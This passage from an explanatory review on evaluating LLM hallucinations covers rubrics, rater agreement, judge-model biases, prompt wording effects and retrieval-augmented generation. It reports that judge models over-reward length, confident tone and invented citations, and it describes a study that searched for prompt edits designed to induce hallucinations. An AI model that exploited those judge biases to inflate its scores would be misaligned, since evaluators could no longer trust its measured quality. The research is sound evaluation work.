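A rubric breaks relevance into yes-or-no questions for a rater. For the law firm, the rater would check whether the summary covers each of the four points in the firm's specification. If the points count equally, a summary that covers three scores 0.75. The firm may want to give the outcome more weight than the names of the parties, since a summary without the outcome is of little use.

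Xu and colleagues scored a further 1,471 tasks with rubrics, which included items such as staying in character as a tour guide. Programs could check about a fifth of the items, and three judge models assessed the rest. Replacing one judge with another shifted a model's score by 5 to 9 points but hardly changed the ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 came first, but its lead may partly be an artefact of its other roles in the benchmark. It also wrote the tasks, produced the responses used to choose which tasks to keep, and served as one of the judges.

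Medicine offers more developed examples. *Current and future state of evaluation of large language models* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reviews methods for evaluating medical summaries and groups the criteria into seven categories: hallucination, omission, revision, faithfulness or confidence, bias or harm, groundedness and fluency. Hallucination, faithfulness and groundedness mostly concern accuracy. Omission belongs to relevance, and fluency is close to format. Bias and harm don't fit any of the three parts of desirability. Revision, the amount of editing a text needs, relates to all three.

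Croxford and colleagues also describe several ways to turn these criteria into numbers. Yes-or-no marks are simple but don't distinguish small faults from large ones. Rating scales, usually with three to nine levels, record more detail but cause more disagreement among raters. Raters can also count correct and incorrect phrases, or edit the text until it is acceptable and count the characters they changed. The character count can badly understate how serious an error is, since correcting a dose from 50 mg to 5 mg changes only one character.

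Another method awards points and penalties. The medical test Med-HALT gives one point for a correct answer and deducts a quarter point for a wrong one. By the earlier formula for error penalties, answering raises the expected score when confidence is above 20% (0.25/1.25), which is a low threshold for medical advice.

### What a total of 24 out of 30 can hide

The Quality Analysis of Medical Artificial Intelligence (QAMAI) adds up ratings of 1 to 5 for an answer's accuracy, clarity, relevance, completeness, source quality and usefulness, for a maximum score of 30. *Enhancing AI Chatbot Responses in Health Care* (Vaira, Lechien and colleagues, 2025) used it to score ChatGPT-4o's answers to 24 questions about head and neck surgery. Three senior surgeons, who didn't know what the study was about, scored every answer and checked whether the references existed.

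When the researchers asked the questions without context, the answers had a median total of 24, although 19 of their 109 references were fabricated. On the theoretical questions, the median was 23 even though source quality scored only 2 out of 5. An answer with the lowest possible mark for accuracy and full marks for everything else would score 26, above both medians. Vaira and colleagues reported all six marks as well as the total, so readers can see that the sources were weak.

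### Agreement between raters

If two raters often disagree about relevance, the score depends heavily on who gave it. The share of cases in which they agree is easy to calculate but can flatter them. Cohen's kappa corrects it for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance)/(1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two raters each mark 90 of 100 answers as relevant and agree on 84. If each marked at random at that rate, they would be expected to agree on 82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82), so kappa is only (0.84 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. For scales such as 1 to 5, weighted kappa treats a one-point disagreement as less serious than a four-point one.

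Vir and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.91 for two people who looked for criteria that GPT-4o had missed, compared with 0.0013 for Liu and Chilton's two raters, who judged the quality of images. Raters seem to agree more easily on concrete questions about a written prompt than on matters of taste. Croxford and colleagues found that many medical evaluations used a single rater and that researchers did not always report agreement, so readers cannot tell whether another doctor would have given similar marks.

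A judge model's scores must agree with human judgments as well as be repeatable. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which strong judges matched human preferences on general chat more than 80% of the time. It also cites two small judges whose scores were highly repeatable but correlated only weakly with those of a human panel.

### What judge models reward

The order in which a judge reads two answers can decide the winner. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) gave four judges 1,200 pairs of summaries each, in both orders. When the judges had to choose a winner, swapping the order reversed the verdict in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the set-up, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random.

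Judges also tend to prefer longer answers, even when they are less clear or less accurate, according to *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026). In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), judges' ratings of wordiness correlated with response length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for human raters. People may have made more allowance for length that served a purpose.

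Some biases directly favour extrinsic hallucinations. *CARE* (2026) reports that judges give too much credit for citations, numbers and a confident tone, even when these are irrelevant. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* adds that fake references and rich formatting sway people as well as models. An invented percentage or court ruling may therefore lower an output's accuracy but raise its relevance score, and could even raise a combined score.

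*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends running each comparison with the answers in both orders and treating a reversed verdict as a tie or sending it to a person. It also suggests telling the judge to penalize unnecessary length and asking it about particular criteria instead of which answer is better. Adding more judges helps with biases particular to one judge, but not with biases they all share. For answers with references, it makes sense to remove fake references before a judge assesses relevance.

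### Four ways to combine the scores

Suppose output A scores 1.0 on accuracy, 0.4 on format and 0.8 on relevance, and output B scores 0.2, 1.0 and 1.0.

| Rule | Output A | Output B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.73 | 0.73 | tie |
| Average with half the weight on accuracy | 0.80 | 0.60 | A wins |
| Product | 0.32 | 0.20 | A wins |
| Minimum accuracy of 0.9 | passes | fails | B is out |
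| Separate scores | 1.0, 0.4, 0.8 | 0.2, 1.0, 1.0 | the reader decides |

An average is easy to understand and gives credit for partial success. It suits tasks in which strength in one part makes up for weakness in another, such as collecting ideas for a party. But the tie shows that, with equal weights, B's perfect format and relevance fully compensate for its being mostly wrong.

A product penalizes uneven scores, and a zero on any part makes the total zero. This makes sense if an output is useless without all three parts. However, a product with equal exponents doesn't show which part failed, so a fully accurate and relevant output with a format score of 0.2 gets the same 0.20 as B. Multiplying also requires a scale that starts at zero, unlike QAMAI's, and the product shrinks as evaluators add criteria. Three scores of 0.9 multiply to 0.73, and six multiply to 0.53.

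Tests with yes-or-no rules already use both averages and products. FollowBench reports the average share of rules that a response satisfies and the share of responses that satisfy every rule, according to *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026). The second measure, like the pass rate in *ComplexIF*, scores each rule as one or zero and multiplies the scores. A response that follows nine of ten rules gets 90% by the average and 0% by the product.

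A minimum accuracy requirement stops format and relevance from compensating for errors. Artificial Analysis uses one in Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, a test of legal work, where a document that passes every criterion but contains a material hallucination receives no credit. The drawback is that a small difference in score can decide the result. If the minimum is 0.90, an output that scores 0.89 fails, and an output near the limit may pass with one judge and fail with another. Evaluators should have a person review these cases.

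Separate scores preserve the most information and show a developer what to fix. But they don't produce a single ranking, so anyone who has to choose between models will end up combining them, perhaps without noticing how.

The cost of errors is the best guide to the choice. If costs grow in proportion to the shortfall on each part, the expected cost of an output is

cost = (1 − accuracy) × Cₐ + (1 − format) × C_f + (1 − relevance) × Cᵣ

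where each C is the cost of a complete failure on that part. Suppose a law firm loses 300 minutes to a completely inaccurate summary, 10 to a completely misformatted one and 20 to a completely irrelevant one. A then costs 10 minutes (0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × 20) and B costs 240 (0.8 × 300). Ranking by this cost is the same as ranking by a weighted average, with weights that come from the task.

Harm often isn't proportional to the number of errors. One invented precedent can do a lawyer far more than a tenth of the harm that ten would, which favours a minimum for accuracy. If the recipient is a program, a single missing bracket can make A worthless, so format needs a minimum as well. But the developer would notice that failure at once and could have the model convert the answer again, whereas B's false statements would trigger no error message. For most factual work, it is therefore sensible to reject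 outputs below a minimum accuracy, rank the rest by format and relevance, and publish all three scores.

### No validated score for desirability

Ronanki and colleagues did not test their definition, and the research on instruction following and medical summaries doesn't validate a single desirability score either. QAMAI comes closest, since Vaira and colleagues call it a validated tool. But it measures the quality of health information by adding six equally weighted scales, which doesn't show that the same sum would work for a court summary or a Python function.

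Validating a score would require an outcome that doesn't depend on the score. The law firm could record how long its lawyers take to correct each summary, choose the weights that best predict this time on half the summaries, and test them on the other half. If the combined score predicted correction time better than accuracy alone did, the firm would have a reason to use it, at least for summaries of judgments.

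## Testing how the wording of a prompt changes the output

The wording of a prompt can change how often a model invents facts. The effect is clearest when a question assumes something false or leaves out information the model needs. The evidence is weaker for other advice about prompts, such as giving the model a role, because many studies change several features of a prompt at once. A good test changes one feature, keeps the questions the same and compares the two answers to each question.

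### Prompt smells

Ronanki and colleagues based the idea of a prompt smell on the code smell in programming. A code smell is a feature of source code, such as a very long function or duplicated code, that hints at a deeper problem even if the program runs correctly. A prompt smell is a feature of a prompt's wording or meaning that results from imprecise writing and can make the output less desirable, harder to explain, or harder to trace back to particular parts of the prompt.

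A vague request for a circle program illustrates the loss of desirability, since the model may write it in Java instead of Python. The example of poor explainability is a prompt that begins "Imagine you're a Python snake slithering around in a circular path". The request for code comes after mentions of snake school and a magical number called pi. The code may well run, but the user can't easily check which part of the story conveyed the task to the model.

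The snake prompt could also make the code less accurate, since it gives pi as "roughly 3.14". A function that used this value would underestimate the area of a circle with a one-kilometre radius by almost 1,600 square metres.

Their example of poor traceability is a chain of three prompts: "write the area function", "write the area parameters" and "write the area formula". The requests overlap, so a user who finds a faulty line cannot easily tell which prompt produced it.

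Ronanki and colleagues then distinguish four cases.

| Prompt | Output | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Well designed | expected | preferred scenario |
| Well designed | undesired | non-replicable scenario |
| Contains prompt smells | expected | non-replicable scenario |
| Contains prompt smells | undesired | standard case |

The table assumes the link between smells and bad outputs that it is supposed to describe. It attributes every undesired output in the last row to the prompt smell, and it labels the two cases that would count against the link "non-replicable" before anyone has tried to replicate them. If 100 flawed prompts produced 30 undesired outputs and 100 good prompts produced 28, the table would attribute all 30 to the smells, although the comparison suggests that they account for about two. The table would also label the snake prompt's result non-replicable even if the prompt produced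 working code every time.

Testing the link requires counts for all four cases. Ronanki and colleagues do not report these counts, but they call for a catalogue of prompt smells and for research on how prompts relate to output quality.

### Six dimensions of prompt defects

*A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collects recurring problems with prompts from research papers and AI companies' guidelines, and groups them into six dimensions.

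| Dimension | Example |
|---|---|
| Specification and intent | "Make it better", with no criteria for what would be better |
| Input and content | a false statement about what a function returns |
| Structure and formatting | a block of code that the prompt opens but never closes |
| Context and memory | a follow-up question without the earlier answer it refers to |
| Performance and efficiency | 20 complete code files in one prompt |
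| Maintainability and engineering | a revised prompt that nobody has tested |

Tian and colleagues wanted the dimensions not to overlap, but some do. They list the 20 code files under performance because long prompts are slow and expensive. The files can also contain more text than the model can take in, which is a problem of context and memory.

The taxonomy defines a defect as an error or shortcoming that makes the output deviate from the user's intent, so the effect is part of the definition, as in the table of four cases. It gives a likely consequence and a remedy for each defect, which makes it a useful list of things to test, but it does not show how much any of them matters.

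Missing and false information are the prompt defects most relevant to extrinsic hallucination, because a model can invent details to fill a gap or build on a false statement. A typing error is less likely to cause either problem.

*Evaluating and Improving Prompt Quality in LLM-Based Assistants* (Reinhard, Sajzev et al., 2026) reviews 21 studies and identifies six criteria for a good prompt: clarity, accuracy, precision, relevance, completeness and conciseness. It describes quantitative measures of prompt quality as underdeveloped. The criteria can conflict, since adding every relevant detail makes a prompt more complete but less concise.

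### Questions with a missing subject

*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested one defect in isolation by removing the main person or thing referred to in each of 142 factual questions. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The answer key stayed the same. Five open models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, answered both versions in May 2026.

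| Response | Complete question | Subject removed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Wrong | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Declined or asked for clarification | 1.7% | 33.7% |

When a question left out its subject, the models declined to answer or asked what it referred to about a third of the time. The hallucination rate among answered questions rose from 39.1% to 52.0%, but wrong answers as a share of all questions fell slightly, so leaving out the subject mainly reduced the number of correct answers. For someone who already has an answer to an incomplete question, though, the relevant change is the increase to 52.0%.

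The models answered fewer of the incomplete questions and may have skipped the harder ones, which weakens the comparison between the two rates. Sadi and colleagues also looked at the 469 cases in which a model answered both versions of a question. In 97 of these, the model was right only on the complete version, and in 20 it was right only on the incomplete one. An imbalance this large would be extremely unlikely to arise by chance (p = 2.1 × 10⁻¹²).

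The effect varied widely between models. Gemma 3 27B's rate among answered questions rose from 41.7% to 60.0%, while Nemotron 3 Super's rose only from 40.7% to 43.5%.

The answers gave little indication that the models were guessing. Wrong answers contained a hedge such as "I think" 27.3% of the time when the question left out its subject and 22.3% when it included it, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 5.7% of the answers to incomplete questions pointed out the missing information or stated which person or thing the model had assumed.

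All the prompts included an instruction to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged requests for clarification. Sadi and colleagues also used the lowest available reasoning settings, and models might detect the gap more often at higher settings.

Similar gaps cause errors when a model supplies the inputs to another program. In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models requests to pass to a software tool, such as a restaurant search. Leaving out a required detail reduced accuracy more than any other change they tried, because models tended to make up the missing value. The user may never see this invented value.

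Adding information to a prompt can help even when a model can already recall the relevant facts. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested frontier models on questions that required them to tell scientists apart. Many wrong answers came from models that had correctly answered separate questions about the same facts. Explicit profile information in the prompt nearly eliminated these errors.

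### How to run a prompt test

To test whether the instruction "Answer in one sentence" increases errors, a developer needs a set of questions with known answers and two prompts that differ only in that instruction. The model version, its settings and the rest of the context have to stay the same. Trying several wordings of the instruction, as Le Jeune and colleagues did, also helps keep the result from depending on one phrase.

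A change in wording must not alter which answer is correct, which developers can easily overlook when they rewrite the question itself. "Tell me about the Swiss capital" and "What is the capital of Switzerland?" are different tasks, so comparing their errors does not isolate the effect of clarity.

The developer should run each prompt several times because the answers vary by chance. Five runs of 200 questions don't give 1,000 independent results, so the developer should first calculate each question's error rate or take its most common answer, and then compare the two prompts question by question.

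The comparison might come out as follows, using the most common answer to each of 200 questions:

| | Right with the instruction | Wrong with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Right without it | 140 | 22 |
| Wrong without it | 8 | 30 |

The error rate is 26% with the instruction (52/200) and 19% without it (38/200). Of the 200 questions, 170 had the same result both times, so they don't help show whether the instruction had an effect. Of the other 30, 22 got worse with the instruction and 8 got better. If the instruction made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 2% of the time. McNemar's test, which Sadi and colleagues used for their 469 pairs, relies on this reasoning. If the developer instead treated the results as coming from two unrelated sets of questions, the difference would be easier to attribute to chance (p ≈ 0.09).

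The people marking the answers should not know which prompt produced each answer. They should record abstentions and requests for clarification separately, since a prompt that makes the model decline to answer more often can reduce errors without improving its answers.

Markers can agree with each other and still be wrong. Sadi and colleagues' two markers agreed on 92.5% of the answers they both checked for correctness, but both had marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers. The team found the problem by comparing the marks with its written rules, and changed 247 marks. It had also registered its hypotheses and planned analysis before marking any answers, which makes it harder to pick out whichever effect looks large.

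### Flawed requirements and missing details in code

In *On the Impact of Requirements Smells in Prompts*, Vogelsang, Korn and colleagues (2025) tested prompts containing flaws that software engineers know from requirements (statements of what a program should do). For example, in the requirement "The system shall generate a report at the end of each day", "the end of each day" could mean midnight or the end of business hours.

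The team wrote 94 requirements for five simple games, including Snake and Pong, and flawed versions of 72 of them. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 then had to decide whether a game's code met each requirement and, if so, which lines met it. The share of flawed requirements varied between prompts. The team ran each prompt five times and used the most common answer.

When no requirements were flawed, both models answered the yes-or-no question correctly about 95% of the time. Accuracy fell by about one percentage point for every ten-point increase in the share of flawed requirements. This small effect was statistically significant (p < 0.001), but the effect on finding the right lines was not (p = 0.055).

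The estimated effect was the same for both tasks after rounding, and the result for the second task narrowly missed the usual significance threshold of 0.05, so we can't conclude that the flaws affected only one task. A larger test might well find an effect on both.

Grammatical flaws, such as vague pronouns and the passive voice, seemed to do the least harm. GPT-4o's yes-or-no answers were right for 98% of requirements with these flaws, compared with 83% of those with contradictions or ambiguous meanings. The two researchers who wrote the answer key also agreed less about the flawed requirements (kappa of 0.74) than about the good ones (0.9), so the key may be less reliable where the models did worse.

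Midolo, Giagnorio and colleagues (2026), in *Guidelines to Prompt Large Language Models for Code Generation*, looked for details that make code fail when they are missing from the prompt. They selected programming tasks that a model had failed ten times in a row and showed the model the error messages until it wrote code that passed. They then asked the model to write a better prompt for the same task, and kept the new prompt if it produced passing code at least once in ten runs.

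The successful prompts added details such as the format of inputs and outputs, conditions that must hold before and after the program runs, and examples. Luck explains little of the improvement, since none of the original prompts produced passing code when the team tried them once more.

However, the models wrote the new prompts after seeing both the errors and a working solution, and a user starting from scratch has neither. The study is good evidence that missing details can make a task impossible, but weaker evidence that developers can tell in advance which details are missing. All four models tested date from 2024.

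### A structured prompt for medical questions

Vaira and colleagues compared plain questions with prompts in a format called SMART, which include who is asking, the purpose, the role the model should play, the style of language and the question itself. In one version, the user is a patient and the model is "the world's leading expert in head and neck surgery".

The structured prompts raised the median QAMAI total from 24 to 27.5 out of 30. The gain was largest for patients' questions (24 to 28) and smallest for theoretical ones (23 to 25). In one cancer case, the answer to the plain question only listed treatments, while the answer to the structured prompt recommended radiotherapy first and gave reasons.

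The evidence on fabricated references is weaker. The plain questions produced 19 fabricated references out of 109 (17.4%), and the structured prompts produced 10 out of 85 (11.8%). Vaira and colleagues did not test this difference of 5.7 percentage points. A rough calculation gives a 95% confidence interval from about −4 to 16 points, so the format may have had no effect on fabrication.

The study also changed several features at once. The structured prompts described the user, assigned the model a role and asked for "the most recent and solid scientific evidence". Any of these could have produced the better ratings, so the results cannot show which part of the format to keep. The team also used only one model, GPT-4o, and asked each question once in each format.

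### Short answers and confident users

Le Jeune and colleagues separately tested two features that are common in everyday prompts. To test the effect of the user's tone, they presented false or controversial claims in three ways, from "Could it be true that..." to "I firmly believe that...". Ten of the 17 models were significantly worse at rejecting the claims when the user sounded more confident, and accuracy fell by up to 15%.

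Instructions to be brief significantly reduced the scores of 11 models, by up to 20%, on a test of resistance to misinformation. The test used questions based on satirical articles and misleading posts. One question asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National won the elections. A model named Italy and described a confidential agreement between the French and Italian governments.

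Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that a short answer leaves no room to explain why a claim is false. This is plausible for a question based on a false story, where a good answer has to correct the question first, but less so for a question such as "What is the capital of Switzerland?" The Decoder reported more broadly that many models give more incorrect information when users want concise answers, but the brevity result supports only the narrower claim about misinformation.

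A user who wants a short answer can reduce the risk by asking the model to correct any false assumption first. Leaving out "I'm sure that" also makes sense when checking a claim, because these words give the model no evidence.

### False premises and step-by-step reasoning in newer models

The second version of the test covered newer models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Berenstein (2025) reports in *Phare LLM benchmark V2* that none of the newest flagship models was significantly more factual than its predecessor from 18 months earlier.

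Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, were better at rejecting false claims that a user stated openly, as in "Is it true that Italy will send troops?" They had no significant advantage when the question only assumed the claim, as in "When will Italy send troops?"

Jung and Gonen's test of invented terms, described earlier, showed the same problem in a model from 2026. The model accepted far more of the terms when asked what they meant than when asked whether they existed. A user who isn't sure that something exists should therefore first ask whether it does.

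Berenstein does not report separate results for brevity and tone. It is still unknown whether those two effects persist in the models of late 2026. All of these tests predate the newest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, though the evidence on false premises and missing information is more recent than the evidence on brevity and tone.

*Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* (Anh-Hoang, Tran and Nguyen, 2025) reports a hallucination rate of 18.1% with prompts that ask the model to reason step by step and 38.3% with vague prompts. However, its example of a step-by-step prompt about the Swiss capital includes the sentence "The capital is Bern", while its example of a vague prompt suggests that the capital is Geneva. If the other prompts were similar, the comparison partly measures the effect of giving a model the right or wrong answer.

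The instruction probably matters less for current reasoning models, which already work through a problem without being told to. Comparing reasoning models with others doesn't settle how much the reasoning itself helps, because the models also differ in their training, as Berenstein points out.

### Permission to abstain and assigned roles

Telling a model that it may decline to answer can greatly reduce hallucination. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested such an instruction on 50 items. Without it, three OpenAI models hallucinated on 30% to 50% of the items. The instruction lowered the rate to zero for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and to 6% for the older GPT-3.5-turbo.

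But GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. A separate mechanism for blocking answers never did this, but 18% to 24% of the items still contained hallucinations. The better choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. For example, a wrong answer about a drug dose does more harm than an unnecessary "I don't know".

The test was small and used old models. The newer models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment also abstained more when the prompt stated a higher penalty for errors, but they still did not abstain enough. Permission to abstain is therefore unlikely to remove all guessing.

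Less evidence supports giving the model a role, or persona. Sadi and colleagues cite earlier research in which personas changed models' accuracy, refusals and biases, but this does not mean that an expert persona makes answers more accurate. *HACK* (2025) includes personas among the prompts it uses to try to induce errors on questions that a model has the knowledge to answer. Telling a model to be "the world's leading expert" gives it no new facts and may encourage a confident tone.

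When Sadi and colleagues added a line saying that the user was a patient, a physician or a researcher, answers to medical questions became about 45% longer, whichever identity they chose. They did not measure accuracy in this part of the study. A longer answer may be more useful, but it also contains more claims that could be wrong.

### The same accuracy with different answers

Rewording a prompt can change many of a model's answers without changing its accuracy. *Rethinking Hallucinations* calls this prompt multiplicity. For example, a model might answer 35 of 100 questions correctly with one version of a prompt and a different 35 correctly with another. Comparing only the accuracy scores would not reveal the change.

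The paper measures multiplicity with two quantities:

- Ambiguity is the share of questions in a test for which at least two versions of the prompt lead to different answers.
- Self-consistency is the probability that two randomly chosen versions lead to the same answer to one question.

Suppose nine of ten versions of a prompt lead to answer A and the tenth leads to B. The question counts as changed under the ambiguity measure, just as it would if all ten answers differed. Self-consistency is 80%, because 36 of the 45 pairs of versions give the same answer. The paper treats an answer as stable at 80% or above, so this question counts as both ambiguous and stable.

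On Med-HALT, the medical test, ambiguity was above 50% for most of the models in the main results, although their accuracy hardly changed. Llama 2 13B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct both got about 35% of the questions right, but ambiguity was about 60% for Llama 2 and 31% for Llama 3. In one example, about a pregnant woman who might have Lyme disease, Llama 3 8B changed its choice of drug when the order of the options changed. The Instruct version kept choosing tetracycline, which carries known risks in pregnancy.

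The Med-HALT result concerns the order of the answer options, not the wording of the question. Wiki-FACTOR is more relevant because its prompt versions were paraphrases. Its ambiguity was around 40%. But a program wrote the paraphrases, and nobody checked whether they kept the original meaning, so some answers may have changed because the meaning of the question changed.

Ambiguity also tends to rise as testers add versions. If each of ten versions independently had a 5% chance of changing the usual answer, about 40% of the questions would show at least one change (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Two ambiguity figures are therefore comparable only if the tests used the same number and kind of versions.

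All the tests were multiple choice, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. The percentages may not apply to current chatbots, but the method does. A developer who compares two prompts should count how many individual answers change as well as how many are right.

### Prompt sensitivity and model variability

Anh-Hoang and colleagues wanted to find out whether hallucinations come from the prompt or from the model. They propose two measures. Prompt sensitivity is how far one model's hallucination rates under different prompts lie, on average, from their mean. If Hᵢ is the rate with prompt i, H̄ is the mean and n is the number of prompts, then

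prompt sensitivity = (|H₁ − H̄| + |H₂ − H̄| + … + |Hₙ − H̄|)/n

Suppose a model has hallucination rates of 10%, 14% and 30% with three different prompts. The mean is 18%, and the rates differ from it by 8, 4 and 12 percentage points. The prompt sensitivity is the mean of these differences, (8 + 4 + 12)/3, or 8 points. Model variability uses the same calculation with one prompt and several models.

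Prompt sensitivity depends heavily on which prompts the tester includes. Without the prompt that produced 30%, the same model would have a sensitivity of only 2 points. Anh-Hoang and colleagues included vague or misleading prompts, which would raise the sensitivity of any model that tends to accept false suggestions.

Some measured sensitivity also arises by chance. If a model's true rate were 25% with all five prompt types, and each measured rate came from 100 independent answers, the average sensitivity would still be about 3 percentage points. Repeating each prompt would show how much of the variation is due to chance.

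The study gives each of five models a score on both measures and divides the scores into high and low at the median.

| Model | Prompt sensitivity | Model variability | Category in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 9.1 points | 4.5 points | mainly the prompt |
| Mistral 7B | 7.8 points | 5.3 points | both |
| DeepSeek 67B | 6.0 points | 8.0 points | mainly the model |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 8.3 points | 6.2 points | both |
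| "Gwen" | 7.9 points | 5.7 points | both |

A median cut-off labels about half the cases high, however large or small the values are. If all five models became ten times less sensitive to prompts, the same ones would still count as highly sensitive. The cut-offs here are 7.9 and 5.7 points. Mistral is below both, so it should be "unclassified" under the study's own rules, but the study puts it in the category for both causes.

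The formula for model variability measures how much several models differ on one prompt, so it describes the prompt rather than any single model. The formula alone therefore cannot produce the table's separate scores for each model. A large difference between models also doesn't show that the prompt is harmless, because a confusing prompt may mislead weak models more than strong ones.

The abstract mentions GPT-4, but the study's list of tested models contains only older open models, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. Prompt sensitivity is still a convenient summary if the tester also reports the rate for each prompt and how much that rate varies across repeated runs.

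The study also introduces a checklist for prompt clarity, with one point each for specifying the role, the output format, the units, the time period, the sources and what to do when unsure. A prompt with five or six points counts as specific and one with two or fewer as vague. Because the last item can include permission to abstain, a specific prompt may reduce errors simply because the model answers fewer questions. Adding the items one at a time in an experiment would help separate this effect from those of the other items.

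### Prompts edited to cause hallucinations

In *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models* (October 2026), Lee, Zhang and colleagues searched for prompt changes that make a model hallucinate, whereas an ordinary test starts with a change and measures its effect. They began with 500 prompts that came with source material. An editor model rewrote a prompt, the model under test answered it, and a judge model scored the answer from 0 to 100 for the severity of its hallucinations. The editor then used the score and the judge's explanation to rewrite the prompt again.

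In the main experiment, Mistral 7B both edited the prompts and answered them, and the average extrinsic hallucination score rose from 25 to 82. Its most common edits were cutting source material and removing instructions that required answers to be supported, such as instructions to use only the source or to say when the source was insufficient. Such instructions appeared in 86% of the original prompts and 64% of the edited ones.

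The increase overstates the effect of an average edit because the procedure kept only the highest-scoring answer from several rounds. A smaller test with 100 other prompts gives a fairer indication. The editor rewrote each prompt twice, once to provoke intrinsic hallucinations and once to provoke extrinsic ones, without seeing any answers or scores. The hallucination score rose for 78 of the 200 rewrites.

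Some edits also changed the task. An expert checked 50 of the final prompts and found that 43 could still be answered from the source, but only 35 of those asked for nothing beyond it. If a prompt asks for details that the source lacks, an unsupported answer is partly due to the prompt.

Lee and colleagues therefore used a model to select 219 prompts that passed stricter checks, including that the source could answer them and that they required nothing beyond it. The answers to 89 of these (41%) still contained unsupported claims. This is the study's best evidence that wording can expose a weakness without making the task impossible. Because the search had selected for prompts that caused problems, the 41% figure is not an estimate of how often ordinary answers contain such claims.

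The team also gave 200 prompts it had developed for one model to four others. All five models, which were small or from 2024, did about equally badly overall, with 107 to 114 answers scoring at least 80. But they failed on different prompts. Only 20 prompts reached that score with every model, and the models' scores on individual prompts were only weakly correlated (0.04 to 0.19). A developer who switches models should therefore rerun the whole set of prompts, including those that worked before.

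## Testing how documents, search and long conversations change the output

Giving a model documents or a search engine usually reduces the number of facts it invents. Search is good at preventing fake references but much less reliable at making a model report the contents of real ones correctly. In long conversations, a model can repeat its own earlier mistakes.

### How retrieval-augmented generation works

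In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software looks for documents related to a question and adds them to the context before the model answers. A typical system first cuts its documents into passages. A separate model turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. When a question comes in, the software computes its embedding, picks the few passages with the closest embeddings, and gives them to the model with the question. With web search, a search engine finds the pages instead, and the model may write several queries before it answers.

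Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) helps most with facts that are rare in the training data, such as a little-known person's birthday, because the model can copy the date from the retrieved passages instead of guessing. But ordinary RAG doesn't guarantee that the answer will match those passages.

Suppose a shop's chatbot answers questions from the shop's handbook, which gives customers 45 days to return a kettle.

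| Failure | What the chatbot does |
|---|---|
| The search misses the right document | It receives the page on warranties and answers "two years". |
| The documents lack the answer | It receives a page on how to pack returns, which gives no time limit, and answers "30 days". |
| The document conflicts with what the model learned | It receives the right page but still answers "30 days", because many shops have that rule. |
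| The cited document does not support the claim | It answers "45 days, with free postage" and cites the handbook, which does not mention postage. |

The third answer is an intrinsic hallucination, and the free postage is an extrinsic one. A customer sees only a wrong answer each time, but the errors need different fixes. A better search would fix the first answer but not the last. Developers need to save the retrieved passages with each answer to tell which fix is needed.

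Some tests leave out the search and measure only how well a model sticks to the documents it is given. The data company Vectara has run such a test since 2023. According to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, the test originally used a specialised detection model. Because such detectors have limitations, Vectara has added a judge model that receives examples of hallucinations labelled by people. A model can score well on this kind of test and still show the first failure in the table.

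### When the documents are not enough

*Sufficient Context* (2024) separates bad searches from bad answers by checking whether the retrieved documents contain enough information to infer the answer. One model judges this for each question. Another then marks each response as correct, an abstention or a hallucination, which here means any wrong answer.

The larger models in the study, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did well when the documents were sufficient. When the documents were insufficient, these models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Smaller models often hallucinated or abstained even with sufficient documents. Insufficient documents sometimes helped by supplying part of what a model needed.

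In the appendix, the prompt for one of the models that judge sufficiency has its definitions reversed, so that "sufficient" means the documents are not sufficient. This may be only a printing error, but anyone reusing the method should read the prompts closely, because a copied prompt could reverse the labels.

Dividing the questions in this way gives a simple formula for the share of wrong answers:

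wrong answers = s × e₁ + (1 − s) × e₂

Here s is the share of questions with sufficient documents, e₁ is the share of those questions the model gets wrong, and e₂ is the share it gets wrong when the documents are insufficient. If s is 80%, e₁ is 3% and e₂ is 40%, the model gets 10.4% of all questions wrong. Raising s to 90% would lower this to 6.7%. Halving e₂ by teaching the model to abstain would lower it to 6.4%, so a developer who can't improve the search can get about the same benefit this way.

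The earlier study of ten open models found that small models still have difficulty abstaining. It tested the models on a mix of unanswerable questions, some of which came with a text that was inadequate for answering them.

### 950 questions with follow-ups and references

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models in conversations where they had to give references for their claims. The test has 950 starting questions, with 250 each on law, scientific research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Most of the legal questions came from an existing collection, and a model wrote the research and medical ones from published papers and guidelines. Half of the research questions are about papers with more than 1,000 citations, and the rest are about papers with 5 to 30, which a model has probably seen mentioned much less often.

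A second model simulated the user. It generated a follow-up question based on the conversation so far, then another after the next answer, so each conversation had three answers. Every question came with an instruction to cite sources at the point of use.

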